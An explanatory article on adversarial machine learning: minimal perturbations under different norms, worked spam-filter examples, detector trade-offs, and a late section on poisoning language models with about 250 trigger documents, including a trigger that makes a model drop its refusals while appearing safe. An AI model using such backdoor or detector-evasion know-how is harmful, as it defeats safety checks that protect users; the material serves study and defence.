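# Testing Classifiers with the Smallest Changes That Flip Their Decisions

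## Classifiers, manipulated data and the distance to a wrong decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or legitimate, or photographs of road signs into stop, yield or speed limit. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning. A programmer chooses the general form of the program, and a training procedure then sets its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it makes few errors on a large collection of examples whose correct classes are known. The usual test of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of new examples that it sorts correctly. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that this test is based on the assumption that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, which excludes the possibility that someone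 has tampered with them.

Spammers, malware writers and many others have a reason to tamper with the data given to a classifier. Adversarial machine learning studies such tampering and the defences against it. One of its basic tools is to measure the smallest deliberate change, or perturbation, to a given input that makes the classifier decide wrongly. This is called the minimal perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, reported that predictive systems, which include classifiers, still dominated industrial use of AI. It also listed cases in which altered images had made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

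### Scores and boundaries

A classifier represents its input as a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel or the frequency of each word. It computes a score from these features and picks a class by comparing the score with a threshold. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where x₁, x₂, … are the features, w₁, w₂, … are their fixed weights, and b is a constant.

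Take an invented spam filter with two features. Let x₁ be the number of sales words per hundred words of an email, and x₂ the number of links per hundred words. The score is

g(x) = 3·x₁ + 4·x₂ − 5,

and the filter marks the email as spam when the score is zero or more. An email with three sales words and one link per hundred words is the input (3, 1). Its score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the filter stops it. An email with one sales word and no links scores −2 and gets through.

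The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. For this filter it is the straight line 3·x₁ + 4·x₂ = 5, with spam on one side and legitimate mail on the other. With thousands of features, the boundary is a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the same arithmetic applies. A neural network, a classifier built from many layers of simple non-linear units, has a boundary that bends.

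A classifier with more than two classes usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes lies where their scores are tied for highest. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) defines the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a negative margin means a wrong decision.

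### Changing the input, changing the training data

Evasion means changing an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. A spammer who deletes links until an email's score falls below the threshold evades the filter without changing it. On the graph paper, this moves the email's point and leaves the line where it was. Poisoning means changing the training data so that the classifier learned from them is faulty, which moves the line. Suppose a spammer adds enough mislabelled messages to the training set to shift the constant from −5 to −14. The unchanged email at (3, 1) now scores −1 and passes.

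One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the classifier assigns inputs with a chosen pattern to a chosen class but can still appear to work correctly on all other inputs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of more than the field's first decade, shows a stop sign with such a pattern that a network classifies as a speed limit sign. An adversary's effort in poisoning is measured differently, for example by the number of planted training examples. The distance to a wrong decision applies to evasion, where the classifier is fixed and only the input changes.

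How hard it is to find a good evasion depends on what the tester can see. With white-box access, the tester sees the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. For the filter, it is just the weights, (3, 4). With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. This is hardly an obstacle for a model as simple as the filter if the output includes the score. For example, the inputs (3, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2) get scores of 8, 11 and 12, from which the tester can work out both weights and the constant. If the output is only "spam" or "legitimate", the tester needs many more queries to locate the boundary.

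An adversary without access to the target classifier's internals can still attack it. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) describes an adversary who collects similar data, has the target label them, trains a substitute classifier on those labels and attacks the substitute with full access. The resulting inputs often fool the target too. For that reason, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats white-box access as a realistic assumption as well as a cautious one. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box adversary always knows something about the target. For example, inserting code that never runs has no effect on a malware detector that analyses what a program does when it runs, so the adversary needs some idea of which features affect the decision.

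By Biggio and Roli's account, Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, that changing a few words could get a message past a linear spam filter and leave it readable. They changed the words with the largest weights first. Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist these attacks, but in 2013 Biggio and colleagues used the gradient of the score to get malicious PDF files past non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. While studying what image networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. They found changes that a person can hardly see, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

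### Four ways to measure a change

"Smallest" needs a rule that turns a change into one number. Such a rule is a norm. Write δ for the perturbation, a list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ with one entry per feature, so that the altered input is x + δ. Four norms are in common use:

- ℓ0 is the count of changed features: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i for which δᵢ ≠ 0.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, signs ignored: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
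- ℓ2 is the straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4) has size 2 in ℓ0, 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. The last three come from the formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p goes to infinity. ℓ0 counts the nonzero changes. It is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling every change would double a norm but does not change this count.

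The four norms can rank the same two changes differently. Take a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under all four norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 has size 10,000 in ℓ0, 100 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. The shift is therefore the larger change under ℓ0 and ℓ1, the smaller under ℓ∞, and equal under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner decline to call any of these norms the right one, since none matches human perception perfectly.

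### The minimal perturbation

With a norm in hand, the definition is short. The minimal perturbation of an input x is the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: the classifier decides wrongly on x + δ.

For an input x that the classifier gets right, the size of the minimal perturbation is the distance from x to the nearest part of the decision boundary beyond which the label is wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call this distance the robustness of the classifier at x. They require only that the label change, while Pintor and colleagues require that it be wrong, but the two conditions are equivalent for inputs that start out correctly classified. If the classifier already has the input wrong, the minimal perturbation under Pintor and colleagues' condition is zero.

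The formula usually comes with two conditions. The altered input must be a possible input (a pixel, for example, must stay within its range of brightness), and its true class must not change. As Goodfellow and colleagues observe, painting a yield sign over a stop sign fools no one, because the sign is now a yield sign. The norm in the formula is a proxy for the second condition, since a small enough change presumably leaves the true class the same. How well this proxy works depends on the kind of data.

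### The example worked through

Back to the filter and the email at (3, 1) with its score of 8. To get through, the email has to lose 8 points of score. Each unit taken off x₁ removes 3 points and each unit taken off x₂ removes 4. Let a and b be the amounts taken off x₁ and x₂. The condition for reaching the boundary is then

3a + 4b = 8,

and the norms differ only in which a and b on that line they make cheapest.

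In ℓ2 the cheapest route is the straight line that meets the boundary at a right angle, and this line runs in the direction of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the formula

δ = −g(x)·w / ‖w‖₂².

Since ‖w‖₂² = 9 + 16 = 25, δ = −(8/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). The altered email is (2.04, −0.28), and its score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0. The length of δ is √(0.9216 + 1.6384) = 1.6, which equals the original email's score divided by the length of the weight vector, 8/5.

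In ℓ∞ only the largest change counts, so moving x₁ as far as x₂ lowers the score further without increasing the size of the change. Both features should therefore move equally far. Setting a = b gives 7a = 8, and the distance is 8/7, about 1.14. In ℓ1 a unit of change counts the same in either feature, so all of the change should go to x₂, where it lowers the score most. The distance is 8/4 = 2. ℓ0 counts only how many features change, however far they move, and changing one is enough. Either lowering x₂ by 2 or lowering x₁ by 8/3 (about 2.67) works.

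Measuring each of these perturbations under all four norms makes the trade visible:

| Perturbation of (3, 1) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.96, −1.28) | 2 | 2.24 | **1.60** | 1.28 |
| (−1.14, −1.14) | 2 | 2.29 | 1.62 | **1.14** |
| (0, −2) | **1** | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| (−2.67, 0) | **1** | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

All four end exactly on the boundary, and the bold figures are the smallest in their columns. The spammers of 2004 were in effect using the method in the third row, since they began with the words that had the largest weights.

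*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives one formula for the distance that applies to any linear classifier and to ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and every ℓp norm between them. The distance is |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 2 when p is 2, ∞ when p is 1, and 1 when p is ∞. This is why the denominator is the sum of the weights, 7, for the ℓ∞ distance and the largest weight, 4, for the ℓ1 distance. The formula holds because, by Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ₚ can move the score by at most ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, and the best perturbation reaches that limit.

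*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a lemma of Melachrinoudis that also gives the size of the change to each feature, which is proportional to the absolute value of the feature's weight raised to the power q − 1. For ℓ∞ that power is 0, so every feature with a non-zero weight changes by the same amount. For ℓ2 it is 1, so the sizes of the changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit. At p = 1.1 it is 10, and x₂ changes nearly eighteen times as much as x₁.

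With two features, the distances 1.14, 1.6 and 2 are close together, but the differences grow quickly as the number of features increases. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features, each of weight 1, and an input with score 8, the ℓ1 distance is 8, the ℓ2 distance is 0.08 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.0008. Changing all 10,000 features by about 0.0008 each can flip the decision, although each change is far too small to matter alone.

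At the boundary, the email's score is 0, which the filter still counts as spam, so the email has to move slightly past it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 for this purpose, which would bring the email's score to −0.16. A filter designer could catch that email by moving the threshold to −0.2, so Biggio and colleagues expect a sensible adversary to go well past the boundary.

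The altered email also has −0.28 links per hundred words, which is impossible. If x₂ must not fall below zero, it can drop by at most 1. That removes 4 points, and x₁ must drop by 4/3 to remove the rest. The ℓ2 distance rises from 1.6 to about 1.67, the ℓ∞ distance from 1.14 to 1.33 and the ℓ1 distance from 2 to 2.33. The ℓ0 distance stays at 1, but the one feature changed must now be x₁.

With several classes, the nearest wrong class may not be the one with the second-highest score. The ℓ2 distance to each rival is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. A rival 2 points behind, with a weight difference of length 1, is 2 away. A rival 3 points behind, with a weight difference of length 6, is 0.5 away, so the minimal perturbation leads to this class.

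### When the boundary bends

For a linear classifier with two classes, changing the norm multiplies every input's distance to the boundary by the same factor, so the order of the inputs stays the same, as long as nothing limits the range of the features. In the email filter, every email's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 7/5 of its ℓ∞ distance and 4/5 of its ℓ1 distance. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proves the general result and concludes that linear classifiers are a poor guide to the effect of the norm, because with curved boundaries changing the norm can do more than rescale the distances.

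A single corner in the boundary can make the nearest piece of it depend on the norm. Suppose the filter also lets through every email with fewer than 1.5 sales words per hundred. The email at (3, 1) is 1.5 away from this new piece of boundary in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, since only x₁ has to change. The old piece is 2 away in ℓ1, 1.6 in ℓ2 and 1.14 in ℓ∞, so the nearest wrong decision is now across the new piece for ℓ1 and ℓ2 but still across the old one for ℓ∞.

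A neural network has many such bends, and no formula gives the distance to its boundary. Testers have to search for the minimal perturbation, typically by treating the boundary as flat near the current point, stepping towards it and repeating. The true distance is at most the size of the perturbation they find, and may be smaller because the search can miss smaller perturbations.

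## Why an adversary who wants to stay undetected keeps changes small

The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary. An adversary has reason to prefer it only if larger changes have drawbacks. They usually do, because a larger change can spoil the input for the adversary's purpose and can attract attention. Early papers dealt mostly with spoiled inputs, and the later debate over whether adversaries really keep their changes small is mostly about avoiding attention.

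### What a change costs the adversary

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a classifier and an adversary who sends malicious inputs. Each feature the adversary changes has a cost, and each malicious input that passes as innocent brings a fixed gain. Changes have a cost because they can make the input less useful to the adversary. For example, a spammer gains nothing from a delivered email if the edits have ruined its sales pitch. The adversary's best plan is to find the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the input through, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage, and to make those changes only if they cost less than the gain.

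This is the minimal perturbation again, but with changes measured by their cost to the spammer instead of by a norm. In the invented spam filter of the previous section, the email at (3, 1) has to lose 8 points of score to get through, at 3 points for each sales word per hundred and 4 for each link. Suppose that cutting one sales word per hundred costs the spammer 1 and cutting one link per hundred costs 2, because customers reach the shop through the links. Cutting sales words then removes 3 points per unit of cost, compared with 2 for links, so the spammer should cut only sales words. Getting through takes a cut of 8/3 sales words per hundred, at a cost of about 2.67. That is worthwhile if a delivered email is worth 3, but not if it is worth 2.50. Once the email is just past the boundary, further cuts add cost without any benefit, because the filter already lets it through.

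Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer trying to evade a filter, using 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter used naive Bayes, a type of linear classifier. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each added word, which allowed up to 20 added words per message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

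They then built a second filter that allows for the changes. For each incoming email, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages for which that email would be the lowest-cost disguise. It missed 93 spam messages disguised with added words, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed when the spam was undisguised. If an adversary always chooses the lowest-cost change that gets past the filter, a defender who knows those costs can predict the disguised messages. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs exactly. They think this is unlikely in practice, though each side can probably make a rough guess.

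The spammer in that game also knows the filter's weights, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call unrealistic. Their adversary can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The adversary starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and turns the first into the second one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the decision must matter to the filter. By repeatedly halving the remaining interval in that feature, the adversary gets as close to the boundary as desired. The adversary then moves each of the other features in turn until the decision flips again, which reveals that feature's weight relative to the first. If the features vary continuously and the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

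Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, make the search harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out which features matter is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Their procedure doesn't need to know which features matter. It starts from a message that passes the filter and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. If all word changes count equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

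To test it, they trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and on the list of words available to the spammer. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and none was more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the search could not start because it found no feature that flipped the decision (16% of runs against one filter, 28% against the other). The median number of test messages ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, which a mail provider might well notice.

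People who are not criminals may also minimise the cost of changing a classifier's decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school picked its students by the number of books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. In the paper's model, acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so getting accepted is worth 2. People the classifier already accepts change nothing, while those it rejects move to the accepted point that costs least to reach, if that cost is below 2.

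Suppose the school wants families that own at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 on the same scale. Families with 51 to 99 books then buy enough to own exactly 100, and families with 50 or fewer buy none. The school can undo the effect by raising the bar to 149, which is just too expensive for a family with 99 books to reach. But a family that really owned 100 now has to buy 49 books it does not want. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a smaller example, in which the bar rises from 50 to 52 and people at 50 and 51 have to pay to reach it.

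Models of strategic classification still commonly assume that people respond to a classifier in exactly the way that benefits them most. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), people raise whichever feature adds the most score for its cost, and they take on no more cost than acceptance is worth to them. Real people are less precise, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the standard model to people whose biases lead them to respond differently.

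### What a detector adds

So far, the adversary has kept changes small only to save effort or to protect a sales pitch. A detector adds another reason, because larger changes are more likely to be caught, even when they take no effort to make. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A detector computes one statistic for each input, such as how unusual its mix of words is. For unmanipulated inputs, the statistic follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector raises an alarm above 2.33, which 1% of unmanipulated inputs exceed. Manipulation of size s raises the statistic by s standard deviations, so the chance of an alarm is Φ(s − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. That chance is 9% at s = 1, 37% at s = 2 and 75% at s = 3.

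The adversary also has to get past the classifier without knowing exactly where its boundary lies. The best guess is that a change of size 1.5 is enough, with an uncertainty of 0.5 (one standard deviation) either way. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore Φ((s − 1.5)/0.5). If the two chances are independent for a given size, the adversary's undetected success is

Φ((s − 1.5)/0.5) · Φ(2.33 − s).

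| Size s | Alarm | Classifier wrong | Classifier wrong, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 37% | 84% | 53% |
| 2.5 | 57% | 98% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.9% | 25% |

An adversary is most likely to fool the classifier undetected at almost exactly s = 2. At s = 3, the adversary fools the classifier nearly every time, but the detector catches three quarters of the attempts. At s = 1, most attempts fail to fool the classifier.

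The best size for a change is half a standard deviation beyond the adversary's estimate of the boundary, because the adversary is unsure where the boundary is. An adversary who knew the boundary was at 1.5 would go just past it and succeed 80% of the time. Halving the uncertainty to 0.25 would move the best size to about 1.9 and raise success to 63%. A penalty for getting caught lowers the best size, to about 1.7 if an alarm hurts the adversary as much as a success helps.

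If the defender lowered the threshold to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector would catch 39% of changes of size 1, and the adversary's best undetected success would fall to 22%. But one in ten unmanipulated inputs would then trigger an alarm. Even at a 1% rate, most alarms are false when manipulation is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 emails a day carry manipulation of size 2, the detector raises about 37 true alarms and 999 false ones, and someone has to review them all. Small changes can go undetected because the defender can't handle more alarms.

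The adversary has less room when it needs many successes. At s = 0.5, a single manipulated input sets off the alarm only 3% of the time. But if the detector averages the statistic over 25 such inputs, chance variation is five times smaller, so the shift is 2.5 standard errors. With the threshold again set for 1% false alarms, a test on the average catches the batch 57% of the time. Checking the 25 inputs one by one would catch at least one about as often (58%), but would also raise a false alarm on 22% of batches with no manipulated inputs.

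Such a test needs about (2.33/s)² inputs to have an even chance of detecting the manipulation, or 22 at s = 0.5 and 87 at s = 0.25. Halving the change therefore lets the adversary manipulate about four times as many inputs before reaching the same risk of detection. Mixing manipulated inputs with unmodified ones helps the adversary even more. If only 5 of the 25 inputs are manipulated, the test on the batch's average detects the manipulation about 3% of the time.

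Searching for the boundary can also expose an adversary. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, discuss a method that copies a classifier by sending it randomly drawn inputs. They point out that these inputs look so unlike real ones that a detector could flag each one individually, even if the adversary spread them over many accounts.

### Do adversaries really need small changes?

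Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who did not intend it as a security test. They argue that a real adversary has some room to change the input and will use it to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Examples that a substitute classifier gets wrong with high confidence are also more likely to fool the real one. They cite attacks by Carlini and Wagner that used such examples to defeat several defences against minimal perturbations.

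Their best evidence on detection comes from the vision system of a humanoid robot, which recognises 28 objects such as cups and detergents. A neural network turns each picture into a list of internal features, and a classifier sorts the pictures by those features. As a defence, the researchers added a rule that rejects any picture whose features lie far from those of the training pictures. The rule worked only against small changes. Larger changes were safer for the adversary because they gave a picture features just like those of the target class, although the picture itself still looked very different from the target.

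Miller and colleagues reply to Biggio and Roli that many applications require small perturbations. They concede that in many settings no person looks at the inputs, and they base their argument on automatic detectors. In their view, Biggio and Roli assume a weak detector that flags an input only when the classifier's confidence is low. (That does not quite fit the robot, whose detector measured distance from the training pictures.) Miller and colleagues say a well-designed detector gets better at spotting manipulation as the change grows.

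A measurement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, supports this. It used Carlini and Wagner's attack and a detector called ADA, which checks whether the activity inside the network looks normal for its class. The share of attacked pictures that both fooled the network and escaped the detector peaked at about 13%, at an intermediate attack strength. The adversary knew the network but not the detector. In earlier work on the same images, the peak was about 25% for an adversary who knew both. Both figures come from one attack and one detector, and they would have been different at another false-alarm rate. They do confirm that undetected success can peak in a real experiment as well as in an invented example.

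Miller and colleagues also show that a change can be small by some measures and still be conspicuous. The JSMA attack alters a limited number of pixels but leaves specks on images of handwritten digits. A clean digit is usually a single connected white shape, so a detector that only counted white shapes scored 0.97 at telling attacked images from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

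The two camps disagree mainly about whether the chance of detection keeps rising with the size of the change. It fell at large sizes with the robot's detector and rose with ADA. The claim by Miller and colleagues that a larger perturbation is always more likely to set off the detector is therefore too strong. It holds for detectors that respond to the manipulation itself, but fails when a larger change makes the input look more typical of the wrong class. An adversary who knows the detector will look for changes that do this.

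Miller and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to know the detector. An outsider can learn a classifier by querying it but usually cannot query the detector, as long as the system does not announce when it detects an attack. This argument is plausible but depends on secrecy. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy can protect a classifier for long, because information leaks, and information about a detector could leak too.

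Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raise a different objection. They ask what real adversaries have to keep intact, and they distinguish five cases:

- The altered input must be indistinguishable from a given original.
- It may look different from the original but must preserve its content, so that a picture of one person still clearly shows that person.
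- It may be anything that a person would take for a real input.
- It may be anything that carries a certain payload, such as a program that still does its damage.
- It may be anything at all.

Only the first case requires changes that nobody can see. In the last three, the adversary can write the input from scratch, so there may be no original to measure a distance from.

Their clearest example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropped edges, an added background or a recording of somebody's television screen. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates do make such changes. The pirate still tries to spoil the viewers' enjoyment as little as possible. But cropping and rescaling a picture, which hardly affects their enjoyment, changes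 almost every pixel and so counts as a large change under the usual norms.

Their example of an adversary who does have to avoid suspicion is a voice assistant command hidden in a television advertisement. They admit that this example is weaker. Stealth matters only if somebody is listening and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud.

Gilmer and colleagues direct this criticism at work that claims security benefits from defences against small changes. They exempt earlier research on spam that limits the number of changed words, because it gives a realistic reason for the limit. It seems right to require such a reason for any limit on size, whether the reason is a detector or a disadvantage to the adversary from making larger changes.

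### What size a tester should try

A tester should therefore begin by asking who or what would notice a manipulated input. If nobody would, as with the boxing stream, the tester should not limit the size of the change, and should try any change that leaves the adversary's purpose intact. A later section covers what counts as a small change to texts, records and programs.

If the adversary is being monitored, a competent one will probably choose the minimal perturbation plus a margin for uncertainty about the model. The less the adversary knows about the classifier, the larger that margin has to be. Miller and colleagues trained a substitute for a network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, using only the network's answers to queries. Over 80% of the attacks that fooled the substitute also fooled the original, but only 56% carried over when the attack had to produce one particular wrong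 class. An adversary who depends on such a substitute and wants a particular error therefore has good reason to go beyond the minimum.

The tester should count an attack as a success only if the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the input. The tester should measure this at several sizes of change, with the detector's false-alarm rate held fixed and reported. Counting wrong decisions alone will make large changes look like the best choice. In the invented example above, it would lead the tester to choose s = 3, where an adversary who must avoid detection succeeds less than half as often as at s = 2.

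The smallest change that flips the decision is still worth measuring by itself, because no adversary can succeed with a smaller one. If the detector catches larger changes more often, its detection rate at the minimum is also a lower bound on its detection rate for all successful attacks on that input. In the example, a detector that catches 20% of changes at the boundary catches at least 20% of those that cross it.

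### Poisoning has two sizes

An adversary who poisons training data has to keep both the size of the change to each poisoned sample and the fraction of the training set that is poisoned small. Miller and colleagues describe the strength of a poisoning attack in terms of these two quantities. For a backdoor, the size of the change is how strongly the planted pattern stands out from the rest of the sample.

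In a poisoning attack, a large change makes a planted sample look odd. Many planted samples can form a visible cluster, because they share a pattern that genuine members of the class lack. A drop in the finished classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs would also make people suspicious. Miller and colleagues therefore expect that success without detection may have a peak for poisoning too, although they measured the curve for evasion.

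Researchers had usually expressed the number of samples a backdoor needs as a percentage of the training data. Larger language models, programs that learn to continue text, train on more data, so a fixed percentage becomes an enormous number of documents for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor's success depends on that percentage.

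The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, the amount earlier research had found to be optimal. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

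The researchers compared the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The effect was about the same across sizes, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues had poisoned 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many.

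Further experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned data to make it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned samples the model had seen predicted the attack's success, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned samples when each training batch contained many of them.

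The experiment closest to classification poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The researchers planted a trigger that makes the model comply instead. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault.

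"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" concludes that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of places to plant a document increases while the number of documents needed stays about the same. The poisoned documents also become harder to detect. If k of N documents are poisoned, and each lies s standard deviations from the clean average on some statistic, the average over the whole set moves by k·s/√N standard errors, which shrinks as N grows. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model trained on roughly 155 million documents. For a test on the average to have an even chance of detecting 250 poisoned documents, each would have to lie about 116 standard deviations from the clean average, compared with about 25 for the smallest model.

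A filter that checks documents one at a time would do much better against this particular attack, since several hundred random tokens in a row are easy to spot. It could probably also tolerate a high rate of false alarms, because discarding 1% of the clean text would do little harm. Souly and colleagues leave such defences to future work. Their experiments vary the number of poisoned documents and how they are mixed into the training data, but provide little evidence about how many an adversary would need if each one were hard to recognise.

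The study also does not demonstrate a complete attack. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the researchers had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that companies apply before release. They also did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters, or more complex behaviour that might take more documents to teach, such as harmful actions by a model that operates other software.

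## What small changes reveal that large changes hide

Small changes would be worth testing even if no adversary had a reason to prefer them, because they make a classifier's errors easier to explain. Suppose a tester alters a photograph of a cat and the classifier calls the result a dog. If the tester repainted half the picture, it may no longer show a cat, it may look so unlike a real photograph that the training data couldn't have prepared the classifier for it, or the classifier may rely on the wrong patterns. If the tester instead changed each pixel's brightness by less than one percent, a person would still see the same cat. Since the classifier got the original right, its response to the change is the likely explanation for the error.

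*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a strict version of this argument. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than that.

Miller and colleagues describe the opposite case, an attack on handwritten digits that counted as successes some altered digits that people could not identify either. A classifier that can answer "don't know" might sensibly reject such a digit, so a wrong label there is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

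The argument is weaker for inputs that are already ambiguous. Only a short stroke separates a carelessly written 4 from a 9, so a small change could alter the right answer. A tester can check for this by asking people to label a sample of the altered inputs.

### Many tiny changes add up

If a perturbation moves every feature of a linear classifier's input by ε in the direction that hurts, the score moves by

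ε · m · n,

where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of features. A picture from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96. Each feature contributes only 0.0003 of this, and random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. An input that started with a score of 0.9 ends up on the wrong side of the boundary.

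A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If the average weight is still 0.01, moving each feature by 1/255 shifts the score by 5.9. Larger inputs can have larger scores to begin with, which would offset some of this shift, but the pixels of an ordinary picture both raise and lower the score, while every part of the perturbation moves it in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For neural networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to make small, and moves each feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

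δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, so it should work well only if the network responds roughly linearly over the whole distance. A network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable to such changes because they are too linear.

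A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. Their photograph example fits the argument better because an ε of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network.

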